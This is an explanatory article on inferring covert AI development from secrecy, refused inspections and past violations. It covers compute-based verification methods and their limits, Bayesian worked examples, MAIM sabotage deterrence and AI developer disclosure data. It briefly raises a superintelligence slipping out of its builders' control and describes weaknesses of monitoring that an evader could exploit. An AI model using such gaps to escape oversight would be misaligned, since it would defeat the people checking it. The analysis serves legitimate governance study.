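# Secrecy, refused inspections and past violations as signs of covert AI development

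## What covert AI development is and why it is judged by behaviour

Covert AI development means building or training AI systems while hiding the work from people who are entitled to oversee it or are trying to. Governments, regulators and researchers can rarely look inside a hidden project, so they often judge it by how its owner behaves.

A state might have a large data centre full of AI chips where other governments suspect engineers are training an unusually powerful AI system. If the state refuses their request to send inspectors, it might be hiding forbidden work. It could also be protecting an intelligence programme that no rule forbids, or the commercial secrets of the firm that runs the data centre. Some states would refuse foreign inspectors on principle, even if they had nothing to hide. The other governments have to decide what the refusal means with little other evidence.

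### Secret, undeclared and prohibited work

Whether the state has done anything wrong depends on what it has agreed to. If no rule requires it to report what it trains, the work is secret but lawful, even if it alarms other states. If the state has agreed to declare every training run above a certain size and does not report this one, the work is undeclared. The violation is the failure to report, because the agreement would have allowed the run if the state had declared it. If the agreement bans runs of that size, the work is prohibited whether or not the state declares it.

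Non-compliance means breaching a binding rule or agreement. It includes undeclared work and prohibited work, but not secret work that breaks no rule. A state can also be non-compliant openly, for example by announcing that it will exceed an agreed limit.

Proposed agreements draw these lines in different places. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China agree to forbid any training run that uses more than a set quantity of computation on covered chips, unless its owner declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. Under this design, failing to declare a run makes otherwise permitted work prohibited. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish limits on data centres from limits on the work done inside them. An oversized data centre would itself violate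 a cap on size, whereas a training run that exceeds a cap on computation could take place in a data centre that everyone knows about. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What outsiders can see

A finished AI model consists of code and weights, the numbers that training produces. Both are files that people can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere. The hardware used for training is much harder to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons for monitoring computing hardware rather than data or algorithms: large-scale training needs a lot of it, it sits in big clusters, outsiders can measure it, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

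Yet an outsider can learn how much computation a data centre performs far more easily than what the computation is for. Wasil and colleagues argue that an observer who could measure the energy reaching a data centre with reasonable accuracy could roughly estimate the number of operations performed there, though such estimates might catch only large violations. In the case of the closed data centre, the estimate would not show whether the operations went into one forbidden model, many small permitted ones, or answering the questions of millions of customers.

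War on the Rocks compares training clusters with missile silos and fermenters, drawing on the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to identify. A fermenter can make beer or vaccines as well as biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. A training cluster falls somewhere between the two. It is often feasible to find because it is a big industrial installation with a heavy power supply, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

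Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that better instruments could tell these uses apart from outside. They expect that sorting workloads by power consumption and similar measurements would be difficult against a well-resourced state, and somewhat more feasible with temporary access to the owner's code, which would require the owner's consent. They are also wary of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because many separate sites can increasingly work together on one training run, and they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

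Even inspectors with access to a site would not learn everything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models inadequate for proving much about them to another party. It is more hopeful about verifying simpler facts, such as how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

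### Proxy indicators and direct evidence

The owner's conduct, by contrast, is often visible from outside. An owner commonly arouses suspicion by keeping secrets, refusing an inspection, or having a record of violating the same rule or a similar one. Keeping secrets can mean publishing nothing about its work or leaving questions unanswered.

Secrecy, refused inspections and past violations are proxy indicators, meaning observable behaviours that are statistically linked to a violation but are not the violation itself. Direct evidence, such as an undeclared data centre or a record of a training run, shows the forbidden activity itself. A proxy indicator can change an observer's estimate of what is happening inside a facility, by a lot or by very little, but it cannot show what the chips there were used for.

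Whether a fact is direct evidence of a breach or only a reason for suspicion depends on what the agreement covers. If states must declare all large data centres, finding an undeclared one is direct evidence of a breach. If the agreement restricts only training runs, the same discovery raises a suspicion, but it doesn't show whether anyone has trained anything there. Similarly, a state that promised to admit inspectors breaks that promise by turning them away, but the refusal is only a proxy indicator of forbidden training. A government that says "they are in violation" after a refused visit may be right about the duty to give access without knowing whether any forbidden training took place.

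### Inspections and remote monitoring

The significance of a refusal also depends on what the inspectors asked for. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site, within a schedule or quota that the parties have agreed. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the inspectors' work included counting the warheads on deployed missiles. For AI, Wasil and colleagues envisage inspectors checking chip identifiers against a declared inventory and examining the chips' activity logs.

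A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at the request of another party to the agreement. The usual model comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. In an AI data centre, inspectors could have enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly which tasks the chips perform. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, which it uses to check on others without asking them.

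A state that blocks an agreed routine visit violates its agreement. A state that allows a challenge inspection but keeps a particular hall closed may be acting within the rules of managed access, so the two sides can disagree about whether it has refused an inspection. Satellites avoid this dispute because they don't need the state's permission, but they don't resolve the uncertainty about a site's purpose. Wasil and colleagues note that national technical means can detect large infrastructure but are weak at identifying violations in software.

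### What a party can breach at the end of 2026

As far as the public record shows, no multilateral treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, so a state that turned them away today would ordinarily not be breaching any obligation. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but no such agency exists.

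The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the outcome of their September summit. China's foreign ministry, as reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said there would also be a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but no comprehensive governance. One of them, the China analyst Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents.

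The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November did little to change this. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged safety coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on one point of substance, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reported terms limits training or lets either side inspect the other's data centres.

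Firms are subject to more binding rules that they could violate. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers over the developers of general-purpose models, and some US states have passed laws on frontier developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes legislation or initiatives in the EU, the United States and China under which oversight bodies conduct audits and developers must document and report what their systems can do. It adds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

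The boundary has moved most recently in export controls. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.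 That many chips would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations if each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate in training.

The legal duties here fall on those who supply or hold the chips. A Chinese company could therefore secretly train a model on rented hardware, and any breach would be by the data centre's operator or its supplier. Anyone who later compiles a record of "past violations" from this period will also have to check what the law was at the time of each one. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current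 claims about the legality of older arrangements contestable.

The same rule uses a proxy indicator. If a data centre declines or is unable to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the warning sign first, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An honest operator with poor records can therefore trigger the presumption as readily as one that is hiding something.

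Voluntary pledges are weaker because they do not bind the firms that make them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported the most prominent one, which the president presented in September after meeting the heads of large AI companies. A firm that broke such a pledge would give outsiders a reason to trust it less, but it would not be non-compliant.

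Most writing on AI inspections therefore concerns agreements that nobody has signed, from bilateral declaration schemes to a draft agreement on superintelligence. Its claims about what inspectors would find are projections, often from nuclear and chemical precedents. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin at once, given access, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of development. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in an October 2026 interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that Washington did not then have the technology to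 verify with confidence whether China had stopped.

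## How much a signal should change the estimate that someone is cheating

When a rival refuses inspections, a government that cannot see what the rival is training still learns something about whether the rival is cheating. How much it learns depends on how often compliant states also refuse, which is easy to overlook because refusal is what one would expect from a cheat. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate in light of new evidence, accounts for how often both cheating and compliant states refuse.

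### Twenty invented states

In an invented example, 20 states have signed an agreement limiting large training runs, and exactly one of them is cheating. The base rate, which is the share of all comparable parties that are in violation, is therefore 1 in 20. Before considering any signal about a particular state, an observer should put the probability that it is cheating at 5%.

Inspectors now ask to visit. The cheating state would refuse with probability 0.8. A compliant state would refuse with probability 0.4, since many governments have other things to protect. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is from a violator than from a compliant party. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

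Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A refusal moves the odds of cheating from 1:19 to 2:19. As a probability, that is 2 / (2 + 19), or about 9.5%. This is nearly double the earlier estimate of 5%, but the state is still very probably compliant.

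Counting states gives the same answer. If the inspectors approached all 20, they could expect 7.6 refusals from the 19 compliant states and 0.8 from the cheat. Only 0.8 of those 8.4 refusals, or about 9.5%, would come from a state with a forbidden project. A state that refuses is therefore much less than 80% likely to be a cheat, even though 80% of cheats refuse.

Now suppose that compliant states refuse inspections with a probability of only 0.05. The likelihood ratio becomes 16, the odds become 16:19, and the probability of cheating rises to about 46%. Cheats refuse as often as before, but a refusal is now much stronger evidence of cheating because compliant states rarely refuse. The refusing state is still slightly more likely to be compliant than cheating, because there were so few cheats to begin with.

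The base rate matters just as much. With the original refusal rates, a refusal would mean an 18% chance of cheating if two of the 20 states were cheating, and a 2% chance if one in a hundred were. Agreeing to a visit also changes the estimate, even before the inspection begins. A cheating state agrees with probability 0.2 and a compliant state with probability 0.6, so consent lowers the estimate from 5% to about 1.7%.

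### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Intelligence analysts use the term "diagnosticity" for what the likelihood ratio measures, which is how well evidence distinguishes one explanation from another. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on psychologists' research into how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* asks analysts first to list every hypothesis they can think of, preferably in a group whose members see things differently. They then list the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, and draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The US National Academies describe this method as perhaps the best-known structured technique that intelligence services teach.

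Analysts read the matrix along the rows, checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. If the evidence fits all of them about equally well, it doesn't help them judge which is true, however sinister it looks beside the hypothesis they already had in mind. For example, Scher and Thiergart note that some methods of detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. A new tunnel complex is consistent with a hidden training cluster, but also with a mine or a military bunker.

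*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an example that is probably more diagnostic: a major AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. The claim is suspicious because few AI companies would have an honest reason to do this. Large spending on weather simulations would be much less odd for a national weather service.

Heuer starts with the list of hypotheses because people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and someone who never considers the right answer cannot arrive at it. A forgotten hypothesis can do a lot of damage to a probability estimate. Suppose that the 19 compliant states in the invented example are of three kinds:

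| Kind of state (invented) | Number | Chance of refusing | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Compliant, with lawful intelligence work at the same site | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Compliant, refuses all foreign inspectors on principle | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compliant, with nothing to protect | 12 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| All states | 20 | | 8.4 |

The compliant states account for 7.6 expected refusals between them, so on average they refuse with probability 0.4, as before. But an analyst who considers only the twelve compliant states with nothing to protect leaves two columns out of the matrix. That analyst will use 0.05 instead of 0.4 and report a 46% chance of cheating, when the right figure is 9.5%.

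An observer can also use the table to decide what to find out next. Suppose the observer established that a refusing state has no intelligence work at the site and has admitted foreign inspectors elsewhere. Seven of the compliant states would then drop out of the comparison. Assuming the cheat would pass the same check, the remaining expected refusals would be 0.8 from the cheat and 0.6 from everyone else, and the probability of cheating would rise to 57%. In this case, checking for lawful reasons to refuse changes the estimate more than the refusal did.

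### When several signals have one cause

Observers rarely have only one signal. Suppose the refusing state also publishes nothing about its AI research and does not answer written questions about its chip purchases. Suppose too that each of these behaviours, like the refusal, has a probability of 0.8 in a cheating state and 0.4 in a compliant one. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would move the odds from 1:19 to 8:19 and the probability to about 30%.

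This is correct if the signals are independent among compliant states and among cheats. Compliant states that refuse inspections must be no more likely than other compliant states to publish nothing or ignore questions, and the same must hold for cheats. Only 6.4% of compliant states (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would then show all three behaviours, compared with 51% of cheats, so the combination would be strong evidence of cheating.

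Now suppose that a general culture of secrecy produces all three signals. States with this culture refuse inspectors, publish nothing and ignore questions, and other states do none of these things. If 80% of cheats and 40% of compliant states have the culture, the same percentages show all three signals. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is therefore 2, and the probability of cheating stays at 9.5%. Once a state has refused inspectors, the other two signals are certain to follow whether or not it is cheating, so they add no evidence.

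Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. The general rule is to multiply the odds of cheating by each new signal's likelihood ratio, given the signals already counted. If silence about research had a ratio of 1.5 among states that had already refused inspections, and unanswered questions had a ratio of 1.2 among states that had both refused inspections and stayed silent, the combined ratio for all three signals would be 3.6 and the probability of cheating about 16%.

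To estimate these ratios, an observer can imagine a compliant state that has already refused an inspection and ask how surprising its silence would then be. It would hardly be surprising if the same security ministry decided both whether to admit inspectors and whether to disclose information. Signals can also share a cause on the observer's side. If three agencies rely on the same informant, their separate reports amount to one piece of evidence.

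Signals can be more informative together than the product of their separate likelihood ratios suggests. Importing many AI chips is unremarkable, and so is declaring no large data centres, but a state that does both has not explained where its chips are.

### The probability at which acting makes sense

The decision to act depends on both the probability of a violation and the harm that would result from acting when there is none or failing to act when there is one. An observer may be right to act on a 10% chance of a serious violation and to ignore a 40% chance of a trivial one.

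Let p be the probability that a state is cheating. If the observer acts and the state turns out to be compliant, the mistake is a false alarm, with a cost C(false alarm). If the observer does nothing and the state is cheating, the mistake is a miss, with a cost C(miss). Each cost is how much worse things turn out than if the observer had made the right choice. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

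p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

With this 10% threshold, the observer in the invented example should not act on a refusal, because the probability of cheating after a refusal is only 9.5%. Comparing the expected harms gives the same result. Suppose that a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Acting against every state that refuses would cause an average of 7.6 false alarms and prevent 0.8 misses, which would do as much harm as 7.2 false alarms.

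But if the observer sees all three signals and treats them as independent, the estimate rises to 30% and the case for acting looks strong. If a culture of secrecy produced all three, the correct estimate is still 9.5%, and the observer would be acting against the state only because it counted the same fact three times.

The margin in this example is tiny, and real margins may be too. If compliant states refused with probability 0.37 instead of 0.40, the chance of cheating after a refusal would be 10.2% and the recommendation would reverse. Nobody could estimate a refusal rate that precisely. An observer this close to the threshold would do better to look for another, independent signal than to try to refine the estimated refusal rate.

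The probability of cheating needed to justify a response also depends on how much that response would harm a compliant state. A written question does very little harm, so a small probability justifies sending one. Cutting off the state's chip supply could do serious harm, so it requires a higher probability. A 9.5% chance of cheating could easily justify sending the question without justifying the cutoff.

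This works only if the observer keeps the estimate separate from the consequences of acting or not acting. A government that wants to act has a motive to inflate the estimate, and its leaders may not welcome an honest one. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that presidents expect clear answers from intelligence agencies for two reasons. They need help winning public support for a policy, and they need to sleep at night, which is easier if one policy is plainly better than the others. Leaders may not get that clarity from the threshold formula, which can justify action against a state that is 90% likely to be compliant. They would find it much easier to defend that action in public by saying "they are cheating" than by saying "they are probably innocent, but we can't take the risk".

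*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) examines the politics and psychology behind two famous errors, including the 2002 claim that Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. That error led to official investigations in three countries, and Jervis had already reviewed the resulting reports in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006).

### When a miss could be catastrophic

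Some writers on AI believe that a miss could be far more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider a state that secretly becomes the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the state might develop new weapons quickly enough to undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate its rivals completely, or might lose control of the superintelligence.

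They conclude that rival states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage before a project gets that far. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks had proposed earlier with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to the criticism that MAIM is coercive by arguing that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression.

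Hendrycks and Khoja do not state their argument as a numerical threshold, but in the formula, the threshold approaches zero as C(miss) grows. If the loss would be permanent domination by a rival or human extinction, even a small chance of a covert project seems to be enough reason to act.

However, an appeal to the stakes alone can justify acting against every state. In the invented example, once a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting falls below the 5% base rate, so the observer should act against every state before any has refused anything. Once a miss is more than 57 times as bad, the observer should act even against a state that has just agreed to let the inspectors in, and the signals no longer affect the decision. Anyone who wants to use a low threshold and still treat refusals as meaningful has to account for the harm of a false alarm.

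Acting on a false alarm may also do enormous harm. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, describes a hypothetical case. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the two nuclear powers begin to escalate. If this outcome would be as bad as missing a real project, the threshold is back at 50%.

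The threshold also rises if sabotage would not work very well, because C(miss) includes only the part of the loss that timely action would have prevented. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress. Suppose a miss causes nine times the loss of a false alarm, but sabotage would avert only a third of the loss from a miss. The ratio then falls to three to one, and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

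Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or miscalculated escalation. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce it. They recommend that states start with milder forms of interference, keep discussing where their red lines are, and develop ways to verify each other's claims. This answer is reasonable but limited. A false alarm does less harm when the first step is mild, which justifies a lower threshold for taking that step.

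The later steps are harder to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival protects its projects against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency, despite milder escalations, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This inference depends on how a peaceful state would behave in the same position. A state whose data centres had just come under attack might well strengthen their defences and stop answering questions, whatever it was training. If peaceful and belligerent states would respond in much the same way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the response is very weak evidence of belligerence.

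A low threshold for acting could also make secrecy a weaker sign of cheating, because compliant states have more reason to conceal what they are doing if they know that rivals will act on slight suspicion. AI Frontiers describes a worse spiral, in which each side expects the other to strike as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to strike first.

Much of the disagreement is about how well states can observe each other and how much time they have. The formula allows only acting now or never acting, but an observer may also be able to wait a month for better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to gather more evidence. The critique in AI Frontiers takes seriously the possibility that the last stage lasts only days or hours, and doubts that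 existing monitoring could keep up. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of cheats and how often they refuse inspections are given in the invented example, but neither is known for AI. There is no public sample of confirmed covert AI projects, so nobody can count how many of their owners turned inspectors away. No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, so there is also no record of compliant states accepting or refusing them. Any probability that a government or researcher gives for covert AI development is therefore a judgement, even if it is calculated with a formula.

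Researchers who need a base rate often have to assume one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between states that try to build nuclear weapons secretly and the detectors that might catch them. Its ten-year risk calculation uses a constant rate of 0.05 attempts a year. Unlike the 5% in the invented example, this rate applies to the whole international system, not to a single state. It implies about a 39% chance of at least one attempt somewhere over ten years. Shared equally among 20 states, it comes to 0.25% per state per year, so someone who took 0.05 as the chance that a particular state was cheating this year would overstate that chance twentyfold.

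Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain even though they can draw on court records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the paper put the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence, so the upper estimate is more than five times the lower one. These figures also measure violations of export law rather than covert AI development, and the new owner of a smuggled chip may use it openly.

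Studies of hidden computing capacity mostly estimate how large a covert project could be, not whether anyone has started one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and uses that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. According to the paper, public information is a poor guide to how small a cluster intelligence agencies could detect by combining all their methods.

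AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, has estimated how much computing power China could divert before an agreement to slow AI development. A comment on the group's post about *Plan A*, the scenario that contains the agreement, quotes the result. A competent effort that began a year in advance would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The interval spans a factor of 14 even though it assumes that China makes the attempt. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

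If the base rate and the likelihood ratio are very uncertain, the probability calculated from them with Bayes' rule will be too. Suppose an observer thinks the base rate of cheating could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the likelihood ratio of a refusal anywhere from 1.5 to 4. The probability of cheating after a refusal could then be as low as 1.5% or as high as 50%. Reporting only "about 10%" would hide most of this uncertainty.

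The calculation is still useful because the whole range of estimates sometimes falls on one side of the threshold for acting. If a written inquiry is worth sending at any probability above 1%, this observer can send it without refining the estimate. If a punitive measure requires a probability of 60%, the refusal cannot justify it under any of the observer's assumptions. For actions with thresholds between those two, officials who disagree can at least work out why. One may think that cheating is common, while the other thinks that compliant states refuse very often. Or they may agree on the probability but disagree about how bad a false alarm would be, in which case more intelligence about the suspected site would not help them agree.

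## Secrecy: when silence is informative and when it is normal

Most AI developers keep a great deal secret, so treating silence alone as suspicious would make nearly all of them suspects. How strongly silence suggests covert development depends on what the developer is withholding, from whom, and what the developer would have lost by disclosing it.

People use the word "secrecy" for at least four practices. A developer can withhold technical details of a model that it sells openly, such as how much computation went into training it. It can also restrict a model to its own staff. A government can classify a programme, which makes revealing it a crime. Or an owner can hide a facility from whoever monitors compliance, for example by disguising a data centre as something else.

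Even parties that obey every rule withhold details, keep models internal and classify programmes, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for disguising a data centre.

### When silence gives away the worst

Silence can be almost as informative as a confession. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a situation in which this happens. Their basic case is a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost.

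The same argument applies to compliance. Suppose five AI firms each have an audit of how well they follow a safety rule, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. Each firm can publish its audit for free, nobody can forge one, and every firm wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Outsiders know that the five audits exist, but not which firm has which score.

If all five firms stay silent, outsiders will assume that each has the average score, which is 3. The firms with scores of 4 and 5 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. The silent firms now average 2, so the firm with a 3 publishes too. Outsiders would then assume that the remaining two firms each have a score of 1.5, so the firm with a 2 publishes as well. Only the firm with a 1 is still silent, and outsiders can tell from its silence that its score is 1.

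Economists call this process unravelling. It happens even if outsiders aren't naturally suspicious, as long as they ask at each step which firms would have gained by speaking.

Real people are less thorough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory with a two-player game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate, so a receiver who thought the problem through would have guessed very low when the sender said nothing.

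Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling stopped early. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so senders had good reason to think that withholding would work. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

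Governments that watch for covert AI projects get very little feedback, so an analyst who reads a rival's silence too charitably or too harshly may never find out. But the experiment doesn't show that outsiders should be more suspicious of AI laboratories in general, because senders in the game had no innocent reason for silence. They had no competitors and no secrets except the number.

### Why good parties stay silent too

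Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure harms the firm that discloses. Suppose that publishing an audit does a firm as much harm as losing 1.2 points of its score, perhaps because the audit describes its training methods to competitors. The firms with 5 and 4 still do better by publishing. Once they do, outsiders assume that the silent firms average 2. The firm with a 3 would be left with the equivalent of 1.8 if it published, so it stays silent.

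Outsiders then cannot tell whether a silent firm has a terrible record or a middling one that was not worth publishing. If the loss from publishing rises to 3 points, even the best firm does better by staying silent, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that unravelling also fails if outsiders are unsure whether a silent party has anything to disclose. In an example with ten firms, two at each level of compliance from 1 to 5, only one firm in each pair has ever commissioned an audit. The five unaudited firms have nothing to publish and no way to prove it. The audited firms with scores of 3, 4 and 5 publish. Those with 1 and 2 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from the unaudited firms. The seven silent firms, five of which have no result to conceal, average about 2.6, so the audited firm with a 2 has no reason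 to publish.

An observer can use these models to decide which silences deserve attention. A party's silence is most suspicious if it certainly has the information, could prove it easily, and would lose nothing else by sharing it. A state that will not confirm the address of a data centre already visible in satellite images comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A firm that will not publish the design of its newest model is far from meeting them, because it could lose its lead over competitors by publishing.

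### How little AI developers disclose

The best evidence on how common silence is comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study of what major developers disclose about their flagship models. The third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in October 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards.

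The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six of the 13 companies it scored, the team gathered the information itself. It used an AI agent to help with the search and had people check what the agent found.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Most of the best-known laboratories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

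Part of the fall from 58 comes from changes in the measurement, not from companies becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the index team raised the bar for several indicators and added new ones. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises readers to interpret the decline with care for this reason. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. The other nine average about 49.

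Some companies' scores fell so far that the new criteria probably don't explain the whole drop. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Mistral lost 37 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6 points under the same criteria. Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the three most transparent companies, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations for training, but it disclosed no figure in 2025.

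Companies disclosed least about their models' training data, training computation, use and effects. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's wider AI Index, adds that developers rarely share their training code.

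An outsider checking compliance with a limit on training computation can learn little from a developer's silence about it, because that silence is normal. If 90% of compliant developers stay silent on a subject, a violator can be at most 1.11 times as likely to do so, and silence could raise an estimated 5% chance that a developer is in violation to only about 5.5%.

Low scores also do not identify the companies most capable of running a large secret project. Midjourney, best known for its image generator, got the same score as xAI, which trains frontier models and owns some of the world's largest data centres. The scores depend partly on how much effort companies put into answering the researchers. Wan and colleagues report that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, but only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to prepare one, down from 74% the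 year before. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by just 5 points, which suggests that a missing report is weak evidence that a company has started hiding something.

If disclosure had no downsides, unravelling should have led the companies in the middle group to publish more, so that outsiders would not confuse them with those at the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to stand out for transparency. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose buyers may ask harder questions than consumers do.

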